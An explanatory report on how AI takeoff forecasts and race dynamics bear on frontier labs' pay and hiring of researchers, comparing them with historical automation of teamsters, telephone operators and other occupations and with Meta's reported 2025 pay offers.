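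*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which a one-year head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. With three evenly matched labs, arriving a month earlier raises a lab's chance of winning by about 1.7 percentage points. If the prize is $1 trillion, that month is worth about $17 billion, and a researcher would be worth $100 million for saving the lab less than five hours. Gan chose the 2.5 figure so that labs in the model would devote half their compute to research, rather than estimating it from real competition.

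In the same model, if every lab publishes its findings immediately, no lab can get ahead, so there is no race to push up researchers' pay. A good researcher would still be valuable for ordinary reasons. More realistically, if ideas leak within weeks, a hire who produces them gives the lab only a few weeks' advantage.

### When compute decides the race

Differences in compute can make the race uneven. Jia and colleagues show how to give one contestant an edge, so that the same effort counts for more. If extra chips make one lab's effort count nine times as much as its rival's, that lab has a 90% chance of winning when both make equal effort, and the $100 million hire is worth $36 million.

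The premium can fall even when labs have the same number of chips, if people contribute little to research strength. If a 1% increase in the quality of a lab's human work raises its strength by only 0.1%, with compute accounting for the rest, the value of the hire falls from $100 million to $10 million.

But Epoch AI's ten experiments show why scarce compute can also make the best researchers more valuable. A lab that can't buy more chips has to get more out of each experiment, which someone with excellent research taste can help it do. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on experiments, making them 1% more productive is worth $100 million even without a race. So scarce compute raises the value of the best researchers when choosing experiments well makes a big difference, but lowers it when the lab with the most chips will win whatever its researchers do.

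### The last human hires before full automation

If AI does almost all the research at several closely matched labs, the decisions people still make could determine which lab wins. The race premium would then be very high for a few people and close to zero for everyone else. Epoch AI expects stars' earnings to keep growing as their work shifts towards managing large numbers of AI agents, and suggests that $100 million a year might not be enough.

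These jobs wouldn't need to last long to justify high pay. In Gan's scenario, racing labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Someone who saved a lab a single day near the start could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, even if AI replaced them months later. A lab that expected this would have reason to offer more money upfront and to pay heavily to keep people from leaving near the end of the race, though total headcount might barely change.

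The premium should fall sharply once AI copies can do the hire's work. Dakhlia and Pecorino's result depends on excellent researchers being scarce, and they would no longer be scarce for a lab that can run a thousand copies of one. A person might still be worth a lot if the copies all had the same ideas and the person had different ones.

The collapse might not happen everywhere at once. Suppose one lab has AI that can replace a star, but its rival doesn't. The first lab gains nothing from the star's work, but in the earlier example, keeping the star away from the rival is still worth $100 million to it. It might keep paying people whose work it no longer needs, at least until the rival catches up or falls too far behind to matter. Benkert and colleagues find that hoarding talent increases hiring and can also increase layoffs when conditions worsen, so jobs that exist mainly to weaken a rival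 may be insecure.

### If the labs are wrong about the prize

Labs bid according to what they believe, so they may pay a premium for researchers even if the prize never materializes. A lab that cares only about the average outcome should pay as much if it sees a 10% chance of a $10 trillion prize as it would if it were certain of $1 trillion. Both estimates could be wrong, and Epoch AI adds that labs may also misjudge how much researcher quality matters.

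One overconfident lab usually can't create a large premium alone. In Dakhlia and Pecorino's model, the contestant with the larger prize hires the talent by paying slightly more than its rival would. If one lab believes the prize is $1 trillion and the other believes it is $100 billion, keeping the star from the other lab is worth $200 million to the first and $20 million to the second. The first lab can therefore hire the star for just over $20 million. A very high price suggests that at least two buyers expect a large prize, or that one buyer has badly overestimated what its rivals would pay.

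The price also doesn't show how much the buyers expect to win. A $100 million premium is consistent with a 0.01 percentage point improvement in the chance of a $1 trillion prize, but also with a one percentage point improvement in the chance of a $10 billion prize. The smaller prize could come from ordinary competition for customers, with no takeoff expected. Labs might pay the premium even if moving a researcher produced no extra research overall, because the hiring lab would improve its chance of winning at its rivals' expense. Epoch AI compares this with high-frequency traders, who spend huge sums to trade slightly faster with almost no benefit to society.

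## Human researchers in models and scenarios of AI takeoff

How much a lab should pay a researcher depends partly on how long AI research will need people. Forecasters have built several models of takeoff that bear on this question. The models seldom mention salaries or vacancies, but each makes some assumption about human researchers. Readers can use that assumption to estimate how much one more researcher would add, and so whether labs would have reason to raise pay, keep hiring or stop.

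### If some of the work always needs people

Many of these models follow the approach of Tom Davidson's 2023 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. According to the forecasting group AI Futures (2025), Davidson's model starts with an estimate of the computing power needed to train AGI, based on the human brain. Davidson divided research on AI software and hardware into many tasks, and estimated how much more "effective compute" AI would need to do all of them than to do 20% of them. Effective compute is the computing power used for training multiplied by the efficiency of the software. As it grows, AI takes over more tasks and research speeds up, which improves the software and increases effective compute further.

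Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but with newer data it points to the late 2020s or early 2030s. Tadepalli lists it among models that set the elasticity of substitution, σ, between 0.5 and 0.67, which makes the tasks complements. The value of another researcher should therefore rise as AI takes over tasks and collapse when few tasks are left for humans, as in the earlier worked example.

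Thomas Kwa built a much simpler model, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). In slightly different notation, its equation for research output is:

R = (L/(1−f))^a × C^b

L is the number of researchers, C is compute, and f is the share of tasks AI can do. As in the task model, people work only on the tasks AI can't do, so L is divided by 1−f. The share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows, approaching 100% but never reaching it. Kwa assumes that a lab's staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10% a year. The median result is 99% automation in 2032, and by 2035 research output is 300 to 3,000 times higher.

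In this model, one more researcher adds a × R/L to research output, where R is output and L is the number of researchers. Kwa's assumptions put a between about 0.1 and 0.35, so doubling the staff raises output by only 7% to 27%. Staff numbers rise about 14-fold between 2026 and 2035, but R grows much faster, so each extra person in 2035 adds roughly 20 to 200 times as much research as in 2026. The value of an extra researcher never peaks, because the last 1% of the work still requires people. Kwa ruled out full automation to be conservative about AI progress, but this makes the model's implications for researchers' pay very optimistic.

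The starting point is uncertain too. Kwa assumes AI could do 25% to 50% of the work in January 2026. Anthropic used what looks like a stricter test, counting only work that AI completed with no more than high-level human supervision. That share was 1% in March 2026 and 26% in August, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

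### If AI eventually does the whole job

In other models, AI overtakes people completely. The best known is part of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month scenario about a fictional lab called OpenBrain. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario's later chapters, first estimates how long a fixed number of people with a fixed supply of chips would need to get from one milestone to the next without help from AI. It then speeds this up by an "AI R&D progress multiplier". A multiplier of 5 means a lab makes five weeks' worth of software progress in one week.

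| Step | Median time for people alone | Multiplier at the start | Median forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| From superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years, with a 15% chance of no gap at all | 5 | About 4 months |
| From there to an AI researcher vastly better than any person | 19 years | 25 | About 4 months |
| From there to superintelligence at every mental task | 95 years | 250 | About 2 months |

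Four years of human work would take almost ten months at a constant multiplier of 5. The forecast is shorter mainly because the multiplier rises towards 25.

The multiplier is only 5 at the first milestone, even though coding gets about 100 times faster, because experiments still take time to run and people still choose most of them. Top scientists direct large teams of AI agents, and their decisions limit the pace of the whole lab. They lose that role at the second milestone, when the lab can run 30 times as many AI researchers as it has human ones, each as good as its best person and 30 times faster. This is equivalent to 900 top researchers for every human researcher, so hiring another person adds almost nothing. The peak in human researchers' value would last about four months.

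The same forecast implies that researchers' quality matters more than their number. In one calculation, researchers already work 30 times faster than normal and are short of compute, and having 30 times as many only triples the pace of research. Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person rather than the median one. Their median answer was 6.25 times. These are guesses from very few people, but a lab that believed them would spend money on better researchers before spending it on more researchers.

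In December 2025, AI Futures replaced this forecast with the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters, compared with eight in Kwa's model. It extends METR's trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete, and treats coding and research taste as separate skills. An Automated Coder could replace a lab's entire coding staff, and a Superhuman AI Researcher would make every human researcher obsolete. Between these two milestones, AI replaces the people with the worst research taste first. Average researchers would lose their value well before the best ones, so pay could become more unequal even as the lab needed fewer people.

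The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an Automated Coder as AI good enough that a lab would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition doesn't predict layoffs, because no lab has to make that choice. A lab could pass the milestone and keep every engineer who still contributed more than they cost, perhaps by supervising agents.

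The Automated Coder's arrival date is also very uncertain. Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. Kwa objects that changing a single parameter, which sets whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last, could move the date from 2028 to 2049. A lab that planned its hiring around this model could conclude that new engineers had either two years of useful work ahead of them or more than twenty.

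### Whether people or chips run short first

In a theoretical 2026 paper on the feedback loop in AI research, Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could keep accelerating if a lab never added another researcher or chip. This would require each doubling of cumulative research to at least double both the AI work that the lab's chips can supply and the limit that human-only tasks place on research. The central estimates are 1.07 doublings of the AI work and 3.45 doublings of the limit, so the first condition barely holds. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion.

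By the same estimates, improvements in software shrink the share of tasks that only people can do by a factor of about 3.2 a year, while AI's efficiency grows about 2.5-fold. Under the task model's wage formula, researchers' pay eventually falls when the first number is larger, as it is here. But Tadepalli considers efficiency growth rates from about 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold a year. At any rate above 3.2-fold, AI labour would become plentiful faster than human tasks disappeared, and each researcher would keep getting more valuable. The rate of efficiency growth, which matters most to whether there is an explosion, could therefore also determine whether researchers' pay collapses.

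Tadepalli also measures past research effort by the growth of lab staff, about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. If staff had grown only 1.9-fold a year and AI had improved just as fast, the estimate of 1.07 would rise to 1.44, because the labs would have made the same progress with less effort. With 3.2-fold growth, it would fall to 0.8. Slower past hiring would therefore make an explosion look more likely. This method stops working once AI does much of the research, because staff numbers no longer measure research effort.

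Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) leaves out human researchers almost entirely. Its main equations define research labour as compute multiplied by AI's efficiency, so adding a human researcher has no effect. The paper focuses on "generation time", the time taken by one cycle of AI improving AI. Capabilities can't shoot up towards infinity unless that time rapidly approaches zero.

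A lab might want fewer people even if their judgement were still good, because their checks could come to take up most of each development cycle. Suppose AI takes 25 days to produce an improved version of itself and people take 5 days to check it. If the AI's part shrinks to a day, the check takes 5 of the cycle's 6 days. A lab in a race would be tempted to skip the check, however much it improved the result. In *AI 2027*, some of OpenBrain's staff do harm by micromanaging their AI teams after they can no longer contribute.

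Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, by contrast, argues that a lab should run no automated researchers if their ideas are no better than those of the best people, because running them takes chips away from experiments. Human researchers would then keep their jobs until AI clearly surpassed them. This argument has already failed for coding, since labs run agents in large numbers. It is more plausible for choosing experiments, but only if automated researchers use a lot of compute. The AI Futures Model assumes that 1% of a lab's compute is enough to replace the research taste of its whole staff, in which case shutting down the automated researchers would free very little compute for experiments. The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu have estimated how easily compute can replace researchers, but their estimates vary too widely to settle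 the question.

### What happens to OpenBrain's staff

The scenario in *AI 2027* is more specific about employment than any of the equations. In early 2026, AI makes OpenBrain's progress on algorithms 50% faster. By late 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, while people who can manage teams of AIs earn a lot. In March 2027, OpenBrain has AI that codes better than any person, and progress is four times as fast as it would be without AI. The lab still keeps its engineers, because managing the AIs takes skills that the AIs lack, such as research taste.

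By June, progress is ten times as fast and most of the staff can't usefully contribute. The best researchers still can, and work increasingly long hours because they know their labour will matter for only a few more months. Hiring of programmers nearly stops in July, when OpenBrain releases a cheap version of its AI to the public.

In June of the scenario, if OpenBrain removed all its people, research would slow by 50%, from ten times the unaided pace to five. The remaining staff therefore account for five times as much progress as the whole lab would make without AI. If that contribution is spread evenly, each person is worth five times what they were worth before automation. If only a tenth of them still contribute, those people are worth fifty times as much on average. Losing one of them might matter less than these averages suggest, because the others could cover some of the work. The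 scenario doesn't specify their pay.

In this scenario, the general hiring freeze is a poor early warning because it comes after research has sped up. By July, OpenBrain has been making about a year's progress on algorithms every month. Junior engineers run into trouble earlier, when AI is at most doubling the pace of research.

### The models side by side

The last two columns of this table are inferences, because none of the models includes a lab deciding whom to hire.

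| Model | Human researchers | Is compute a bottleneck? | When one more person adds most | When hiring would stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's 2023 model | Do the tasks AI can't do | Partly, because research needs it for experiments | Late, but before AI can do the last tasks | After progress speeds up |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Fixed number | Yes | Between superhuman coder and superhuman researcher | After: for coders at a multiplier of about 5, for researchers at about 25 |
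| AI Futures | Growing, but more slowly over time | Yes, for experiments | For coders, before the Automated Coder; for the best researchers, shortly before AI matches their taste | After, starting with coders and weaker researchers |
| METR | Doubling yearly until 2029, then growing 10% a year | Not a hard limit, because more labour can make up for it | Never peaks | Never |
| Tadepalli | Fixed number | Only compute for running AI | Partway through, at the central estimates | No hiring, by assumption |
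| Ord | None in the main equations | Compute scales the AI workforce, but generation time is the key limit | Before the model begins | Before the model begins |

In most models where AI can replace human researchers, progress speeds up before the replacement happens. The models don't include the risk, described earlier, that a lab won't recoup the cost of training a junior recruit in time. A lab that believed one of these forecasts might therefore stop hiring juniors a year or two before the forecast date when it could manage without them.

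### Predictions that have already come due

In the *AI 2027* scenario, each OpenBrain researcher manages a team of AIs by January 2027. Anthropic seems to have reached this point early, since its agents already work several times as many hours as its employees.

The scenario's prediction of "turmoil" for junior engineers in late 2026 looks partly right, though it is too vague to score precisely. The blogger Vivek Haldar notes that fewer junior software engineers have jobs but that openings may be increasing. He also notes that AI's role is hard to separate from the end of low interest rates and the pandemic hiring spree. The fall in the junior share of technical hires at Anthropic fits the scenario better.

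Forecasts of headcount have held up reasonably well. *AI 2027* compared OpenBrain's security in early 2026 to that of a fast-growing company with about 3,000 people. Anthropic passed that size between the end of 2024 and September 2026. Its workforce, including non-research staff, grew roughly 2.7-fold a year over that period, faster than the doubling Kwa assumes. AI Futures expects the leading lab's workforce growth to slow, but there is no sign of that yet at Anthropic.

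The predictions about obsolete researchers and frozen hiring aren't due until mid-2027, and probably later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the scenario's authors, found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If progress continued at that pace from the scenario's publication in April 2025, the hiring freeze would move from July 2027 to about autumn 2028. It also concluded that AI was speeding up work in late 2025 by about as much as the scenario had assumed for early 2025. Continued hiring in December 2026 is therefore only weak evidence against the scenario.

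### Headcount as an assumption

Most of these models can't predict hiring, because their builders choose the headcount in advance. In Kwa's model, recruitment slows sharply in 2029 whether AI can do 60% or 99% of the work by then, so the model can't show whether automation caused a hiring slowdown that year. Tadepalli holds headcount fixed, which is a sensible way to isolate what AI contributes but rules out the change an outsider would be watching for.

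If Kwa's model were extended to let a lab divide its research budget freely between people and compute, the most productive split would give people between 12% and 35% of the money, however much of the work AI could do. Spending on researchers would grow at the same rate as the budget, and the supply of qualified people would determine how much of the increase went to higher pay and how much to extra staff. The lab would not freeze hiring, even at 99% automation. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, people's share of a sensible budget would fall to almost nothing within months of the first superhuman AI researcher.

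Kwa's model and *AI 2027* both predict enormous acceleration, so the speed of progress alone wouldn't show which was right about researchers. As in the task model, how labs divide their spending would be more informative. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one frontier lab's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such labs employ. They want policymakers to consider requiring labs to report how they divide research spending among people, compute for experiments, and compute for running AI researchers.

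## Pay and jobs in earlier occupations before they were automated

Earlier occupations provide evidence, which takeoff models do not, of what workers and employers did as automation approached. Pay sometimes rose before the jobs disappeared, but the reasons differed by occupation. In at least one occupation, pay collapsed while the number of workers was still growing.

### Teamsters before the motor truck

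In 1910, more than 400,000 American men worked as teamsters, hauling goods in horse-drawn wagons, and the country had only about 10,000 registered trucks. *Obsolescence Rents* (Cavounidis, Chai and colleagues, 2024) studies what happened to the teamsters over the next twenty years. They argue that pay in an occupation expected to disappear can rise before demand for its workers falls, because young people stay away from it. They call the extra pay an obsolescence rent.

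Suppose a working life has two halves, and other jobs pay $100 in each. A young man considering driving a horse team thinks there is a 50% chance that trucks will have taken over by the second half. Driving a team would then pay only $60, and it would be too late for him to switch. To make up for the risk, the job has to pay about $113 until trucks take over. An older man with only one half left will take it for anything over $100. So young men hold back until the shortage of drivers has pushed up the wage, and the higher wage draws in some older men.

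Workers need extra pay for the risk of automation only if changing jobs is difficult. If every teamster could leave as soon as trucks arrived, nobody would need it. The model also predicts that when the machine arrives, pay temporarily drops below its eventual level because too many people are stuck in the occupation.

Cavounidis and colleagues tested the model on complete US census records, linking individual men from one census to the next. They date the "anticipatory dread" to between about 1910 and 1919, when trucks were clearly coming but nobody knew how soon. In a comparison published in *Scientific American* in 1913, horses pulling half-ton or two-ton loads still cost less per mile than gasoline trucks built for the same loads. Trucks then proved their usefulness in the First World War, and surplus army trucks flooded the civilian market.

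The number of teamsters fell 17% between 1910 and 1920, then 49% in the following decade. Young men had begun to avoid the work well before the collapse of the 1920s. Men who were 30 in 1920 were about two-thirds as likely to have become teamsters from another job in the previous ten years as men who were 30 in 1910, and those who were already teamsters were about 80% as likely to have stayed. Among the oldest men, the rates of entering and staying both rose.

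Pay records are much sparser, consisting of union wage scales for drivers of two-horse teams in five cities, starting in 1913. The drivers' pay relative to similar trades, such as carpenters and painters, was 8.1% higher in 1919 than in 1913 to 1916. It then fell 19.8% in a single year.

### Could something else explain the teamsters' pay?

A fall in the number of young recruits wouldn't explain why older men became more likely to become teamsters, though it would age any occupation. General labourers, who often moved into and out of teamster work, showed little of the same pattern, so older men in general hadn't changed their habits. Falling demand can't explain the rise in pay either, since it would have pushed wages down.

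The First World War is harder to rule out as a cause. Teamsters' relative pay began to rise in 1917, when the United States joined the war, and the army's needs could have created extra work for them. Cavounidis and colleagues counter that rail freight volume was flat from 1916 to 1920, apart from a dip in 1919. This only partly answers the concern, because railways carried goods between cities, while teamsters mostly carried them within cities.

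The union probably didn't cause the rise in pay, because fewer than 30% of teamsters belonged to it and the results are similar without Chicago, where it was most militant. Employers may have paid more because the remaining teamsters were older and more experienced, but the data can't show this. The 8.1% rise was also only marginally significant, so the evidence that pay rose before automation is much weaker than the evidence that the workforce aged before it.

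An earlier version of the study, NBER's *Occupational Choice in the Face of Technological Disruption* (2024), found similar ageing among dressmakers and milliners, whose customers were turning to ready-made clothes from department stores. The proportion of young women in these trades fell between 1900 and 1910. Employment then halved in the 1910s and fell by another third by 1930.

Cavounidis and colleagues also looked for obsolescence rents in more recent data. They compared Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne's 2013 estimates of how likely computers were to replace people in each of 702 occupations with changes in 301 large occupations between 2005 and 2019. Employment grew 3.5 percentage points a year more slowly in an occupation rated certain to be computerised than in one rated completely safe. Weekly earnings in the at-risk occupation grew about 0.4 points a year faster, or roughly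 5% over the period, and its workforce also aged faster.

A repeat of the test covered only occupations that had grown between 2005 and 2013, to exclude those that computers might already have harmed. The differences were smaller but in the same direction. Adjusting for workers' age, education and other characteristics weakened the effect on pay for the full period, though not for the years after 2013. The rent has therefore appeared more than once, but it has been modest each time.

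Today's truck drivers may be in the same position as the teamsters. The evidence on their pay and numbers is mixed, and the decline in new entrants is clearest among men aged 30 to 45 rather than among the youngest. Cavounidis and colleagues note that self-driving trucks have seemed five years away for a decade. If the comparison with teamsters holds, workers can respond to a forecast of automation long before it comes true, or even if it never does.

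### Telephone operators

In the early 1900s, operators connected every call on AT&T's network by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger had already invented a mechanical replacement in 1889, but AT&T didn't install its first dial telephones until 1919 and didn't finish converting its network to dial until 1978.

Telephone operators' pay also seems to have risen before automation, because AT&T needed more and better operators than it could easily find, not because fear of the dial telephone kept young women out of the job. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) explain in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that manual switching became much harder as the network grew. An area with 45,000 subscribers has over a billion possible connections. In its records from the late 1910s, the company complained of a shortage of operators and of rising wages.

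It is less clear that high wages caused the automation. According to Mass Moments, a local history project, operators in New England won a raise by striking in 1919, and the company then decided to depend on them less. But in 1917, AT&T's engineers had already recommended dial service for large cities. Feigenbaum and Gross also find no sign that dial service came sooner where local employment was higher; the size of the market mattered much more.

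The number of operators in the telephone industry kept growing after 1919, from about 135,000 in 1920 to 182,000 in 1930. It fell to 153,000 in 1940, after the Depression, and then rose again. By the late 1940s, most of AT&T's telephones had dials. The company's number of operators peaked in those years at more than 350,000, according to *Telephone Operators*, an article in ETHW, an online encyclopedia of engineering history.

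When smaller cities switched to dial telephone service, the number of young women working there as operators immediately fell by 50% to 80%. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) used newspaper reports and company archives to date the switch in 261 of these cities, and compared them with more than 2,500 that hadn't switched by 1940. The remaining work, such as long-distance and emergency calls, was more complex and went to more experienced staff. Nationally, young white American-born women, the group AT&T mainly hired, fell from 72% of the industry's operators in 1910 to 28% in 1940.

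Up to 40% of operators left each year, so AT&T could shrink its workforce quickly without dismissing anyone. The company later argued that this turnover accounted for most of the lost jobs, but census records suggest that existing operators suffered as well. Ten years later, operators whose city had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still be operators than those in other cities. Those who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have any job than operators of the same age in other cities. Young women who entered the workforce later mostly found other work, as typists, secretaries or waitresses.

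There are no good figures for telephone operators' pay during the transition. The 1940 census, the first to record wages, shows no clear difference in young women's pay in cities that had just switched to dial service, but the data can't rule out a change of 10% in either direction.

Just before switching to automatic equipment, telephone exchanges also hired temporary staff for jobs that would end once the new equipment was working. An outsider who saw those vacancies could have concluded that operators had good long-term job prospects.

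### Weavers, bank tellers and radiologists

Britain's hand-loom weavers benefited at first from the automation of a different job, spinning. Spinning machines made yarn cheap in the late 1700s, so there was much more of it to weave. Estimates published in 1910 by the statistician George Henry Wood put cotton weavers' earnings at about 23 shillings a week in 1805. Plain weaving was easy to learn, so many people took it up. The number of weavers rose from roughly 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820, while their earnings fell to about 8 shillings a week.

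Power looms were not yet the main reason for the fall in handloom weavers' pay. Edmund Cartwright patented one in 1785, but Britain still had only about 14,000 of them in 1820. Employment in handloom weaving held steady until around 1830, then collapsed to about 43,000 by 1850. Pay therefore fell long before employment did, the opposite of what an obsolescence rent would produce. Young people with few alternatives kept entering the trade despite its poor future, so there was never a shortage of weavers to push pay up.

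Cash machines are the standard example of automation that didn't destroy jobs. The economist James Bessen reported in 2015 that the average American urban bank branch went from about 20 tellers in 1988 to 13 in 2004. Branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened 43% more of them in urban areas. On these figures, the new branches made up for about four-fifths of the jobs lost at existing ones. The first American cash machine opened in 1969, yet the country still had around 600,000 tellers in the late 2000s. By 2023 it had about 350,000, as customers moved to online banking and banks closed branches.

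In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read medical images better. In 2025, Deena Mousa reported in the magazine *Works in Progress* that American programmes were offering a record 1,208 training places in radiology that year. Vacancy rates were at an all-time high, and average income was $520,000, which was 48% more than in 2015, or about 10% more after inflation.

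A better explanation for radiologists' higher pay is that hospitals want more scans read and it takes years to train someone to read them. An obsolescence rent is less likely, because training places would probably have gone unfilled if young doctors were avoiding the field. Radiologists also spend much of their time on other work, such as talking to colleagues and patients.

### Which part of the job disappears

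Newcomers could do the remaining work more easily in some of these occupations than in others. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) uses descriptions of job tasks to measure how the skill needed in more than 300 American occupations changed between 1980 and 2018. As the paper's theory predicts, pay rose and employment fell where automation removed the easier tasks, while pay fell and employment rose where it removed the harder ones.

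Computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks lost tasks such as recording transactions and were left with harder problems, so their pay rose and their numbers fell. Inventory clerks lost their more skilled tasks, so their pay fell and their numbers rose. Thompson gives MIT Sloan the example of taxi drivers, who once needed to know local streets in detail. Satellite navigation made that knowledge unnecessary, which led to lower pay and many more drivers. Ride-hailing apps probably contributed too, by making it easier to start driving for money.

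Autor and Thompson distinguish changes in how demanding an occupation's tasks are from changes in how many tasks it has. Employment tends to rise when an occupation gains tasks and fall when its tasks become more demanding. The number of research tasks AI can do would therefore be a poor guide to researchers' pay without information on how hard those tasks were.

Pay can thus rise while employment falls either because people fear a machine will take over the job or because one already does part of it. Teamsters' pay rose while horses still did most of the hauling, but accounting clerks' pay rose after computers had taken over part of their work. AI already writes much of the code at frontier labs, so if the labs start to employ fewer researchers at higher pay, the clerks are probably the better comparison.

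### The order of events

| Occupation | New entrants | Pay | Total employment | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teamsters | Young men stay away from about 1910 | Rises from 1917 to 1919, then crashes | Falls slowly in the 1910s and by half in the 1920s | About 22 years from the first commercial truck to the crash in pay |
| Telephone operators | Fall sharply in each city when it switches | Rises before automation, by AT&T's account; unclear afterwards | Grows until the late 1940s, with a dip in the 1930s | About 30 years from AT&T's first dial telephones to the peak in jobs |
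| Hand-loom weavers | Keep arriving until about 1820 | Falls from about 1805 | Grows, holds steady, then collapses after 1830 | About 45 years from the patent to the fall in jobs |
| Bank tellers | Banks keep hiring for new branches | Stays low | Holds up until the late 2000s, then falls | About 40 years from the first American cash machine |
| Radiologists | Record number of training places in 2025 | Rises | No fall so far | No fall nine years after Hinton's warning |

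Only the teamsters clearly followed the order that the theory of obsolescence rents predicts. Pay for operators and radiologists rose because employers wanted more of them. Pay and headcount have both been rising at Anthropic, which looks more like AT&T in the 1910s than like the teamsters.

### How far this applies to AI researchers

Obsolescence rents are too small to explain the highest pay at frontier labs. Suppose a researcher could earn $500,000 a year elsewhere for 20 years, but joining a lab meant two years of work and then no career at all. To match the $10 million they would give up, the lab would have to pay $5 million a year, far less than the $30 million or more that stars reportedly earn. Even $5 million is probably much too high, because AI that could replace AI researchers would also threaten many of their other career options. A teamster worried about trucks could become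 a carpenter, but if all of a researcher's alternatives look equally risky, they have no reason to demand extra pay to join a lab.

Researchers also receive much of their pay in shares, so a researcher whose lab automates its own research may lose a job and become rich at the same time. Teamsters had no such stake in the companies that made trucks. Owning shares makes the risk of losing the job easier to accept, so a lab shouldn't need to pay as much to compensate for it. The shares may even attract young people who want to own part of the company before it stops needing them.

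Timing could weaken the mechanism further. The teamsters' rent developed because young men had most of a decade to avoid the trade before demand collapsed. A doctorate usually takes about five years, so someone who decides against starting one in 2026 would otherwise have joined a lab around 2031. If AI can do the research by 2029, that decision comes too late to cause a shortage. Applications to doctoral programmes might therefore be a better sign of what young people expect than lab salaries are. Research engineers can move from other software jobs within months, so an obsolescence rent could appear sooner for them.

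The fall in the junior share of Anthropic's technical hires resembles the ageing of the teamsters, but young men avoided driving wagons, whereas labs may have stopped wanting beginners. Data on junior pay would help distinguish these explanations, since pay should rise if young people are staying away and stagnate or fall if labs don't want them. Figures on young software engineers are ambiguous in the same way.

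AI researchers are also few. Census data on hundreds of thousands of teamsters can reveal a change in the age at which people enter the work, but frontier labs employ only thousands of people each, so one lab recruiting more professors could shift the average age. A census every ten years would also be too infrequent to track the change if AI research were automated within three years.

Unlike teamsters, researchers build the technology that may replace them, so they should see it coming sooner than most people. But an organization that builds a technology may still adopt it slowly. AT&T made its own switching equipment, employed its own engineers and had plenty of capital, yet took almost 60 years to convert its network to automatic switching. Switching was connected to billing, telephone numbers, handsets and nearly everything else the company did. Research at an AI lab is similarly connected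 to other work, since the person who chooses an experiment also has to get computing power for it, persuade colleagues and answer for the result.

But much of AT&T's delay came from replacing equipment in thousands of places, many of them too small to justify the cost. A lab can give a new model to all its teams in a day, so in that respect it is more like one telephone exchange than the whole network. An exchange typically spent two or three years preparing for a changeover that took a few minutes, and during the preparation it still employed its operators and even hired temporary ones.

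## Reported pay packages and talent acquisitions since 2024

AI researchers have no published wage scale like those in union contracts, and most of what outsiders know about their top pay comes from journalists, who depend on leaks, headhunters and executives at rival labs. The best-known figures come from the bidding war of summer 2025, when Meta tried to catch up with other labs by hiring away their staff.

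### The bidding war of 2025

In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that Meta was offering many of his staff $100 million signing bonuses and even more than that in annual pay, but that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted (Nolan, *Meta's $100 million signing bonuses for OpenAI staff*, 2025). Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was personally recruiting a "superintelligence" team of about 50 people, after developers had given the company's Llama 4 model a lukewarm reception.

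The following week, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, objected to the suggestion that Meta was making such offers to everyone. He was speaking at a staff meeting that was leaked, according to Shibu (2025), in *Meta's Chief Technology Officer Says Sam Altman Is 'Being Dishonest'*. Lucas Beyer, who was moving from OpenAI to Meta with two colleagues, called the claim that they were getting $100 million each "fake news". When a commenter guessed that Altman had chosen the number to make anyone Meta approached feel underpaid, Beyer agreed and called it a brilliant move, according to Gerut (2025), in *Former OpenAI researcher Lucas Beyer pours cold water*.

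Bosworth's denial was narrower than it sounded. According to the technology writer M.G. Siegler, he also told staff that Meta was paying a premium for a few leadership roles, and that the $100 million was not a sign-on bonus but "all these different things". Siegler also quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from the same month that Zuckerberg had offered $100 million packages to some people. According to Ning, Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed that the offers were real and thought them quite cheap for what the recipients could contribute. Altman was probably right about the size of the largest offers, but misleading about how many people got them and what the money was for.

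In July, *WIRED* reported that Meta had made at least 10 very large offers to OpenAI staff, with packages of up to $300 million over four years, according to OODA Loop's *Here's What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*. Bloomberg, *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* then reported pay figures for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on large models; Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old who had left his university course; and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab.

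| Recipient | Reported offer from Meta | Who reported it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI researchers | Up to $300 million over four years, with more than $100 million in the first | *WIRED* | At least one refused |
| Ruoming Pang | About $200 million over several years | Bloomberg | Joined in July 2025 |
| Matt Deitke | $125 million, later up to $250 million over four years | *The New York Times* | Refused the first offer and accepted the second |
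| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion over at least six years | *The Wall Street Journal* | Refused, then joined months later for an undisclosed amount |

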